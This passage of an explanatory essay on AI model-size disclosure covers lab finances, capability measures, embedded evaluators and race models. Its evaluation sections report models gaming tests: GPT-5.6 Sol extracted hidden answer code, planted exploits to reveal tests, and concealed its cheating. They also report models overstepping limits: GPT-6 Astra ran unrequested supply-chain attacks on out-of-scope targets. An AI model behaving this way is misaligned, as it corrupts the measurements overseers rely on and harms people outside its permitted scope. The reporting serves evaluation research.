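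SpaceX's accounts reveal less about xAI itself. They combine its Grok models, X and its AI computing business into one "AI segment", which lost $6.4 billion in 2025 and another $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*. Those totals don't show how much Grok lost. The Innovation Attorney, a legal newsletter, complained that the filing gave no separate figures for Grok subscriptions or for sales of access to xAI's models, and didn't report how much of the company's 1 gigawatt of computing capacity was in use.

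Musk controls SpaceX through shares with ten votes each, and the holders of those shares elect a majority of the board, so outside shareholders have about as little power as Anthropic's. The practical difference is that Musk likes to talk about parameter counts. SpaceX's listing in June increased the legal risk of his posts, because the antifraud rules apply to a chief executive's social media as well as to formal filings. In 2018 the SEC charged Musk over a tweet claiming he had secured funding to take Tesla private, and he and Tesla each paid $20 million to settle. A case over a wrong parameter count would be much weaker, since the SEC would have to show that the error was material.

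### Labs inside larger groups

Alphabet and Meta publish audited accounts every year, but these cover the whole group and don't give separate results for its AI lab. US accounting rules let a company break down its results by the divisions its top managers use to run the business. Alphabet reports results for Google Services, Google Cloud and its smaller ventures, and puts the costs of developing its general AI models in a separate line for group-wide activities. Meta reports results for its apps and its virtual-reality business.

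This makes it hard to estimate even how much computing power the labs have. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates it in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

| Lab | Estimate for the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | about 1.7 million | Power capacity that OpenAI disclosed |
| Anthropic | probably 1 million or more | One known Amazon campus and an OpenAI memo |
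| xAI | 600,000 to 700,000 | Two known data centres and reports of smaller ones |
| Google DeepMind | slightly under half of Google's 4 million | A guess at how Google divides its chips |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | perhaps half of Meta's 2.3 million | Outside estimates of how Meta divides its chips |

Google and Meta together owned about a third of the world's AI computing power, and Epoch AI guesses that their frontier labs used roughly half of that. The rest went to other uses, such as serving cloud customers and choosing which ads and posts to show. The 4 million figure for Google includes a three-month allowance for new chips to come into use, but the 2.3 million figure for Meta does not.

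The uncertainty about the split is large enough to change the ranking. DeepMind would have more computing power than OpenAI if it used over 43% of Google's 4 million. Epoch AI's guess of slightly under half is too close to 43% to establish which lab has more. The public knows less about the computing power of DeepMind, which is part of one of the world's largest listed companies, than about that of OpenAI, which published its capacity without being required to.

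### OpenAI and its foundation

OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 left a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, in control of a public benefit corporation that runs the business. The foundation appoints the company's board and held about 26% of its shares at the time, slightly less than Microsoft. As a US charity, the foundation has to file a public tax return listing its income, grants and senior salaries. The return doesn't have to include the company's full accounts or the size of its models.

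OpenAI stopped publishing parameter counts while a nonprofit already controlled it, so nonprofit control does not guarantee openness. The nonprofit's mission is to ensure that advanced AI benefits humanity, which is compatible with OpenAI's argument that secrecy is safer.

Much of what outsiders know about OpenAI's finances has come from other companies or from court. Microsoft has to include its share of OpenAI's losses in its own results. In the quarter to September 2025, these losses reduced Microsoft's profit by $3.1 billion, which implied, at a stake of roughly 27%, that OpenAI had lost around $12 billion. Epoch AI cites testimony by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI is also preparing to go public. It would then have to publish the same kind of accounts as Anthropic, and could give the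 same reasons for leaving out model size.

### DeepSeek, Zhipu and MiniMax

DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer, and has never had to publish a prospectus. Even so, its technical report on DeepSeek V3 gives 671 billion total parameters, 37 billion active ones and 14.8 trillion training tokens. Outsiders can use the last two figures to estimate the model's training compute, about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but nobody outside OpenAI can reliably do the same for GPT-5.

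In the same report, DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. Many journalists nevertheless treated this as the cost of developing the model. Full financial accounts would have made that mistake easier to spot, because they would have included DeepSeek's spending on chips and staff. DeepSeek discloses much more about its models than about its finances, while Anthropic does roughly the reverse.

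Zhipu and MiniMax, which both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, are fairly open about their finances and model sizes. Hong Kong requires a prospectus to contain enough information for a reasonable person to form a sound opinion of the shares and the company's finances. Zhipu's prospectus gave revenue of about 312 million yuan for 2024, and MiniMax's gave about $30 million. The listings made these figures public, but the sizes of the companies' open-weight models are public because they released the weights, which they could also have done as private firms.

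### Suppliers, investors and former staff

Some outsiders know much more than the public. Cloud companies that sell access to a lab's models have to run them on their own machines, as Amazon and Google do for Claude, and anyone who knows the total size of the stored weights can estimate the parameter count closely. Encryption and contracts may keep most of these companies' employees away from the files, but whoever reserves memory for a model has to know roughly how much it needs.

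Under terms the companies published in October 2025, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology included model architecture and weights. A Microsoft engineer with permission to open the weight files could count the parameters.

A cloud provider that only rents out chips can see less. It knows how many machines the lab uses, how much power they draw and perhaps which ones constantly exchange data. At 8 bits per parameter, one copy of a 5-trillion-parameter model needs at least eight standard servers of eight H100s, while a 2-trillion-parameter model needs at least four. A provider that saw servers working in groups of eight might suspect a very large model. But labs also spread smaller models over many servers to answer more users at once, so the size of a group gives at best a rough upper limit on the size of the model.

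Chip suppliers have reason to ask about model size because it helps them plan for the memory and bandwidth their customers' future models will require. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. Several suppliers are now also shareholders. The Tech Portal reports that AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares in a private sale alongside the public offering. Anthropic's prospectus describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by business partners like these. They probably learned whatever they know about Claude's size as suppliers, since owning shares gives them little right to technical details.

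US rules on selective disclosure may make a parameter count easier to share privately. A listed company generally can't give material information to favoured investors before it tells the public, unless those investors agree to keep it confidential. If a parameter count isn't material, the rule doesn't apply, so Anthropic could tell a large shareholder and refuse to tell everyone else.

Suppliers' own filings can reveal facts about a lab too. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, counted 999 SEC filings that named Anthropic between 1 January and 17 July 2026, before Anthropic had published any of its own. One of the most informative was SpaceX's, which disclosed that Anthropic would pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power from May 2026 to May 2029, or about $45 billion in all (*SpaceX S-1 Filing*, 2026). The public learned this five months before it could read Anthropic's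 prospectus. Such disclosures are mostly about money, though, because a supplier has to disclose what matters to its own investors. Even when a company must publish a contract, SEC rules let it black out details that are immaterial and that it normally keeps private.

Former staff may know exact parameter counts, and California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, doesn't enforce most agreements that stop people from joining a competitor. But former staff still can't lawfully pass on trade secrets, and someone who left before a lab trained its latest model may know only the size of the previous one.

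Rivals use this information to make their own estimates. In the memo that Epoch AI used, OpenAI estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025, about 70% of OpenAI's. Yet Anthropic's reported cloud bill for the year was only a little over 40% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic's spending may have risen sharply late in the year, which could explain the difference. The memo could also be wrong, since even a well-connected competitor may have only a rough idea of another lab's capacity.

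### SpaceX and Musk's figure for Claude Opus

Epoch AI describes an agreement for Anthropic to rent computing capacity from SpaceX, covering all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Musk, who implied that Claude Opus has 5 trillion parameters, may have learned its size through this arrangement, but the agreement alone does not show that he did.

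The dates don't support this, because Musk posted the figure in early April 2026 and the agreement began in May. The two companies may have been negotiating in April, and Anthropic might have described the machines it needed, but there is no public evidence that it revealed the size of a model. The origin of the figure isn't publicly known. Musk could have got it from a former employee, a shared supplier or an analyst's estimate, or he could have guessed.

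Musk also had a reason to make Grok look efficient that week. SpaceX had filed confidentially for its public offering on 1 April, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026), so he was about to ask investors to buy shares in SpaceX, which included xAI.

A new figure from Musk would deserve a little more weight than his April figure, because SpaceX may now be able to see how Anthropic uses its Colossus servers. But SpaceX presumably owes Anthropic confidentiality, so Musk would have more reason to keep quiet about anything he learned from them.

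## Which other measures tell outsiders more?

Test scores and outside evaluations are better evidence of what a model can do than its parameter count, and many are public. But they have their own problems, and nearly all the public ones describe models that companies have already released.

### Training compute

Training compute is the measure closest to size, because it is roughly six times the active parameters times the training tokens. It therefore reflects the amount of training text as well as the size of the model. However, it wouldn't have shown that Chinchilla was better than Gopher, since the two used about the same amount of compute.

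Lawmakers have practical reasons to base their thresholds on compute. A developer has to plan a training run in advance, so a legal duty can start before there is a model to test. An inspector can also check the figure in a second way, from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × seconds × top speed of a chip × share of that speed achieved

DeepSeek published enough about V3 to check an estimate of its training compute against its chip time. The model's parameter and training-token counts imply about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Pre-training took about 2.7 million chip-hours, so each chip averaged around 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. That is about a third of the chip's top speed at 16 bits, which is believable, so the two disclosures support each other. An inspector with OpenAI's chip records could do the same check for Astra, but the public doesn't have those records.

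The amount of compute used to train a model doesn't show how well the developer used it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal research in 2026. It estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. An outsider who tracked only the size of Anthropic's training runs would have missed the speed-up.

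METR attributed most of it to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of it. The two views don't strictly conflict on compute, because a company can spend more on experiments and staff without speeding up the growth of its final training runs.

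There don't seem to be any well-supported public estimates of training compute for individual closed frontier models of 2026. Newer figures mostly cover whole companies. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That sum includes the cost of serving customers and running experiments, so it gives only a very loose upper limit on what any one model cost to train.

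### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Benchmark scores measure performance directly, but a single benchmark doesn't stay useful for long. Epoch AI finds that the best models all tend to score close to the maximum on a benchmark within one to three years. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks into one scale.

The index compares benchmarks through the models that took more than one. GPT-5 mini, for example, scored 78% on a set of mock competition problems in mathematics but 19% on FrontierMath, so FrontierMath is harder. With enough such overlaps, Epoch AI can place two models on the same scale even if they never took the same test. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve that relates a model's index value to its expected score. In its simplest form, the curve is:

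expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (index value − difficulty)))

A model whose index value equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and two models have values of 164 and 166. With a slope of 0.3, they would score 98.5% and 99.2%, so the test barely separates them. With a slope of 0.1, they would score 80% and 83%. Benchmarks with steep slopes distinguish well between models near their difficulty, but scores quickly approach 100% above it.

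In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported index scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models. By a rule of thumb that Naam cites, five points correspond to a doubling of the length of task a model can complete with 80% success, so Astra's two-point lead over Fable 5.1 would correspond to tasks about a third longer. The order depends on the subject. Astra scored 170 on the mathematics version of the index, a record, but only 164 on the software version, where Fable 5.1 scored 167.

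The index needs only test results, and Epoch AI publishes its code, so outsiders can repeat the calculation. Google DeepMind funded the paper that describes the method, and some of its researchers helped write it, but Epoch AI has full rights over the index. A bigger concern is that the index inherits the faults of its benchmarks. Training a model to do well on popular tests, or giving it a better harness than other models, will raise its score more than its general ability. Combining many benchmarks reduces the effect of one bad test, but it doesn't help if most of them share a bias towards tasks that a computer can mark.

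### Task time horizons

METR's time horizon is easier to interpret, because its unit is human working time. METR estimates how long each of a set of software tasks takes a person and records how often a model succeeds at each. It then fits an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The set has over 100 tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. A 12-hour horizon refers to the time a person would need, not the time the model works, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains. The model may finish much sooner.

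*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports METR's time-horizon estimates as about 4 minutes for GPT-4, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. If GPT-5 is smaller than GPT-4, as unconfirmed accounts suggest, ranking the two by parameter count would have wrongly put GPT-4 ahead.

METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5 to 66 hours. To find where a model starts to fail, METR needs tasks that the model can't do, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones. Ordinary benchmarks have the same saturation problem.

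GPT-5.6 Sol was also difficult to evaluate because it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

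| Treatment of cheating attempts | Sol's 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

A hypothetical example shows why the rule matters so much. Suppose Sol makes ten attempts at very long tasks, solving three honestly, failing three honestly and cheating on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success and 50% if METR discards those attempts. The task length at which Sol succeeds half the time is therefore shorter than these tasks in the first case, longer in the second and the same in the third. Discarding attempts also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which explains the very wide interval.

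METR didn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. The 11.3-hour figure is probably the most useful for someone who wants work done without cheating, but it may understate Sol's ability, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it properly.

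Time horizons are open to objections even when nobody cheats. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that the tasks are contrived and that the human completion times come from a very small and biased sample. METR acknowledges that a computer can mark every task and that none requires working with others.

Naam compares the benchmark with work inside AI companies. He finds that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmarks were 41 and 33 times as long. Part of this gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, and a specialist may be up to ten times faster. Even if the full factor of ten applied, benchmarks would overstate the length of real tasks by a factor of three or four. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks, so the exact ratio is uncertain, but employers clearly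 can't treat a time horizon as the length of job they can hand over to a model.

### Evaluators with special access

Some tests require a version of the model that the public can't use. If a released model refuses a dangerous cyber request, the tester learns about its safeguards but not its underlying ability. OpenAI (2026) says in a post on outside cyber evaluations that some evaluations use lowered safeguards for this reason.

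The UK government's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its release with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. According to TNW's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they rely on, in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. Nobody had asked for the attacks, and their targets were outside the permitted scope. An ordinary customer couldn't have measured this, and no public benchmark score or parameter count would have revealed it.

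OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of Sol, presumably one without the usual guardrails. METR could also read the model's raw reasoning, and OpenAI told it about incidents inside the company. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's cheating and concealment were so easy to see, since this suggested OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. If a later model seemed much better behaved, it might just have learned to avoid detection, and METR thinks traditional pre-release testing can't show whether it had.

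The drawback of special access is that the public has to trust both the evaluator and the developer. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish the post. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information.

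### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside a lab with about the same access as an employee. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can't veto the six employees' findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly dispute.

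The independent evaluators at Anthropic cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. A parameter count is normally part of the architecture, so even these evaluators may not know how large Claude is. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic fears leaks because the evaluators may also work for other companies, though it generally tries to share architectural details when the stakes justify it.

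Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has a narrow assignment and needs approval to publish. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, will also evaluate models, but Accenture has business ties to Anthropic. Anthropic pays for the work directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. An open letter from a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess.

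OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research will send a team of six for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will spend six weeks examining the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse what happens inside the models.

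These projects are useful, but thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is right that they fall short of employee-level access. The evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and can speak only to some staff. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also saw the agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge. OpenAI describes the arrangements as a first phase, so it could still widen them.

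### Models that the public can't test

A public leaderboard can rank only models that someone has been able to test. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI therefore had a newer model than the one at the top of the ECI, but outsiders couldn't measure how much more it could do.

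Sometimes a company instead publishes work by a model it hasn't released, as OpenAI did in October 2026 with 722 mathematics manuscripts. Many include proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, so mathematicians can verify those results without using the model. OpenAI says the others could contain errors. But a collection of finished proofs doesn't show how often the model fails or how much computation each success takes, so it can't replace a benchmark score.

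METR's study of Anthropic shows that unreleased models can change estimates of AI progress. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had earlier estimated a speed-up of 1.7 times, which rose to 1.9 when METR included newer models that weren't yet public. Anthropic had finished training three of these between July and October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that someone who saw only the public models could argue that there had been a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change in pace.

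The 1.9 comes from Anthropic's own version of the ECI, and METR warns that an index of easily checked tasks may exaggerate the real improvement. Outsiders can't examine the rest of the case because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up could help others go faster. His concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement with little means of checking it.

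In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the prediction errors of the company's base models, including unreleased ones. OpenAI measures these errors on internal code that it keeps out of the training data. The measure is log-perplexity, which is the loss that scaling laws predict. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began solving open problems in mathematics. If the logarithms are natural, these figures correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the right next token.

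Perplexity closely tracks progress in pre-training but can miss gains made afterwards. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that it hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. Most of that gain came from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which don't necessarily lower the base model's loss. Perplexity began to improve again with GPT-5.3, which is some evidence against 新智元's claim that OpenAI kept a GPT-4o-era base until GPT-5.5, though further pre-training of an old base could also lower its loss.

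Losses are hard to compare between companies because they depend on the test text and on how a model divides text into tokens. Microsoft avoided both problems by using OpenAI's test text, with permission, and dividing it into tokens the same way. Its MAI-2 Base had a loss of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Anthropic hasn't published a comparable figure.

For released models, the ECI is probably the best single public measure, and time horizons can serve as a rough check. For unreleased models, the public depends on what developers publish and what evaluators with special access may report.

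| Measure | Can outsiders check it? | Can a developer game it? | Does it cover unreleased models? | Does it compare labs fairly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | Only with open weights | Yes, by adding parameters that few tokens use | Only if the developer announces it | Poorly, because designs and training differ |
| Training compute | Rarely for closed models | To some extent, for example by distilling a larger model | It could, but developers rarely publish it | Partly, but it ignores efficiency |
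| Epoch Capabilities Index | Mostly, though some test questions are private | Yes, by training for the tests | Not normally | Fairly well, if test conditions match |
| METR time horizon | Partly | Yes, and the model itself may cheat | Only if the developer gives METR access | Fairly well for weaker models, poorly near the limit of the tasks |
| Evaluators with special access | Mostly not, so the public has to trust the evaluator | Less easily, but the developer controls access | Yes | Poorly, because each lab grants different access |
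| Base model's prediction error | Not without the private test text | Yes, by choosing favourable text | Yes, if the developer publishes it | Only with the same text and a common unit |

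## How does knowledge of model size affect the AI race?

In an AI race, a lab or state gives up caution for speed because it fears falling behind. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly describes racing as a willingness to sacrifice some safety for a competitive advantage. The fear depends on what a lab believes about its rivals' models, and a parameter count is one of the few definite numbers that might shape that belief. In theory, knowing more about a rival can make a race either safer or more dangerous, but there is little evidence that knowing the size of a rival's model has done either.

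### Racing to the precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race between teams that each want to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ, and then chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

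A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A larger μ means that capability matters more relative to cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues compare three conditions: no team knows any team's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows all of them. Suppose there are two teams, with e = 1 and μ = 2.

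If neither team knows anything, both choose complete safety. Cutting safety by one percentage point would raise a team's chance of winning by half a point, but it would also add a point of disaster risk in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss cancel, so neither team has a reason to cut safety.

If each team knows only its own capability (c), its best choice is to set its safety level (s) at c/2. Weaker teams take more risk because they are more likely to need it to win. With capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2, the teams choose safety levels of 75% and 60%. The stronger team wins, with a 25% risk of disaster.

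If both capabilities are public, the stronger team risks losing if it keeps its safety level at 75%. Its score would be 0.75, which its rival could beat with a safety level of just under 45%. The leader therefore cuts its safety level to 30%, so that the rival could win only by dropping all precautions and guaranteeing a disaster. The risk of disaster rises to 70%. But if the capabilities were 1.8 and 0.5, the leader could choose complete safety and still win, whereas it would have accepted a 10% risk if each team knew only its own capability.

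Public knowledge therefore makes lopsided races safer and close races more dangerous. The table gives the average risk over all possible capabilities, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| Teams | μ | Enmity | No knowledge | Own capability only | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
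| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Complete ignorance is always the safest condition in this model, but real labs know at least something about their own work. The more practical comparison is therefore between the last two columns, where either condition can be safer. With five teams, what they know hardly matters because the competition is dangerous regardless.

### Adding luck

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, extended the model to allow for luck. Two states compete, and the one with the higher score probably wins, but not certainly:

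chance that the leader wins = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead))

The lead is the difference between the two scores, and m measures how decisive the race is. A team with a lead of 0.2 has a 55% chance of winning at m = 1, 73% at m = 5 and 98% at m = 20. As m grows without limit, the model becomes the two-team version of Armstrong and colleagues' model.

Both studies find that complete ignorance is safest and that enmity adds danger, but they differ on public knowledge. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that it is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive. In a less decisive race, luck matters more, so a small sacrifice of safety gives little advantage and even close rivals have less reason to make it. In their plotted example (μ = 1.44 and enmity 0.9), public knowledge becomes more dangerous than private knowledge once decisiveness (m) reaches about 6.

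The difference may be small even then. With the same values and no luck, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a risk of about 49% whether knowledge is private or public. These results are therefore a weak basis for a general policy of secrecy.

It is unclear how decisive the AI race is, so labs have to act on their beliefs about it. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress could add to the risk. Announcements of model size might contribute to this hype. A lab that believes the biggest model reliably wins will consider the race more decisive, and have more reason to cut corners, than one that thinks methods and luck matter too.

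### A parameter count as a noisy signal

Neither study covers a signal like a parameter count. In both models, competitors know a rival's capability either exactly or not at all, and they correctly understand how capabilities vary.

A model's parameter count leaves a lot of uncertainty about its capability. Among very large models, size explains little of the variation even in factual recall, the ability most closely related to size. A lab that learns a rival's parameter count is therefore still much closer to knowing only its own capability (private knowledge) than to knowing every lab's (public knowledge).

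A lab that judges rivals by parameter count might also overestimate one whose model is large, or underestimate one whose model is small but well trained. The effect on the race depends on whether the rival's lead is real and visible, imagined, or real and hidden.

### A real lead that rivals can see

Emery-Xu and colleagues give two examples of the effects of a visible lead. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed the United States that it was slightly behind. President Eisenhower gave new priority to a satellite programme he had allowed to move slowly, and the first American satellite followed four months later. By contrast, most states without nuclear weapons are so far behind the nuclear powers that a race would be futile, and they have accepted a treaty against building such weapons. The visible gap only partly explains this, because the treaty also offers help with civilian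 nuclear technology and carries the threat of retaliation.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) examines how people react to falling behind, using the choices of 338 participants in a two-player game. In each round, a player moved one step with a Safe choice or 1.5 steps with an Unsafe one. Unsafe choices also earned more immediately but raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

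Players' odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if their opponent had just done so. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered those odds by about a quarter. The second result is fragile because it lost statistical significance when the analysis left out first-round choices, and the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction for players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves.

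These findings were also exploratory. Fernández Domingos and Han had registered predictions about the level of risk and players' attitudes to it, and the data supported neither prediction. The participants weren't running AI labs, and they knew exactly how far ahead or behind they were. Still, the experiment suggests that seeing a rival take risks may matter more than being behind. If so, news that a rival had skipped its safety tests would be more dangerous than news of its model's size.

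### The missile gap

The best-documented case of an imagined lead is the missile gap. In the late 1950s, many American officials believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). The Soviets had successfully tested one in 1957, before the United States did, and Sputnik drew attention to the achievement. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". He later acknowledged that he had been bluffing, according to an earlier manuscript of the paper by Emery-Xu and colleagues.

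American agencies disagreed widely about how many missiles the Soviets would have. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) records their forecasts from 1960. The later estimate comes from the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*, and the last row comes from Emery-Xu and colleagues.

| Source | Soviet ICBMs or launchers in 1961 |
|---|---|
| Army and Navy forecast | 50 |
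| CIA forecast | 150 |
| Air Force forecast | 200 |
| US estimate, September 1961 | 10 to 25 |
| Later figure | 4 |

The United States had about 40 at the time, so the gap was in its favour. The September estimate was much better than the forecasts but still at least two and a half times too high. The analysts thought it stood "on firmer ground than any previous estimate", according to the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961). British analysts had made more accurate estimates from much the same raw intelligence because they started from different assumptions.

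The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) argues that the intelligence estimates contributed to the crisis but didn't cause it. It blames the impression that Soviet missile and space achievements made on analysts, politicians and the public. This explanation is plausible, though the CIA had an obvious interest in defending its estimates. The achievements were real, but people wrongly inferred from them that the Soviets had a large stock of working missiles. According to another CIA essay, better evidence from spies, intercepted communications and photographs closed the gap in knowledge in late 1961.

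Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous build-up by revealing its true strength. But the United States went from about 40 ICBMs in 1961 to over 1,000 by 1965, so most of the build-up came after it had learned the Soviet Union's true strength. The earlier false belief about that strength may have started programmes that were then hard to stop, but it can't fully explain the build-up. Correcting a mistaken belief about a rival's AI might likewise fail to stop spending that the belief had helped to justify.

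Even an accurate parameter count can make a state seem to lead the AI race when it doesn't. If a state announced a 10-trillion-parameter model that its developer had trained badly, inspectors could confirm the size and rivals could still overestimate the model's capability. An accurate count of Soviet missiles, by contrast, would have ended the belief in a missile gap, because American officials wanted to know how many missiles there were.

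### A hidden lead

Secrecy can also make a race worse by hiding a real lead. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily but more slowly than capabilities can. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety. The firms can avoid this by pacing, meaning advancing no faster than safety does.

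Each firm develops no faster than safety advances because it expects the other to start racing if it speeds up. But if firms see only each other's released models, one can race and build up a lead before the other notices. If safety advances at half the top speed of development, a firm that races unnoticed for six months gains a lead equal to three months' work at top speed.

We can use the model to calculate how long a delay an agreement could survive. Suppose a year of development at top speed raises a firm's profit by 82% and lowers its rival's by 26%. Suppose also that safety advances at half the top speed, firms discount future profits at 40% a year, and the risk of disaster is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety.

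| Disaster risk (annual rate) | Longest delay at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| below 15% | Pacing can't last |
| 16% | about 3 months |
| 20% | about 18 months |
| 25% | almost 4 years |
| 30% or more | Any delay |

The numbers are only illustrative, but the pattern is that when the danger is moderate, an agreement may depend on firms finding out quickly what their rivals have built. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before release, for example through embedded evaluators.

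This conclusion differs from Armstrong and colleagues' because the firms can respond to each other. In *Racing to the Precipice*, each team chooses its safety level once, so it can use information only to judge how much safety it needs to cut. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can also use information to punish a rival that breaks an agreement.

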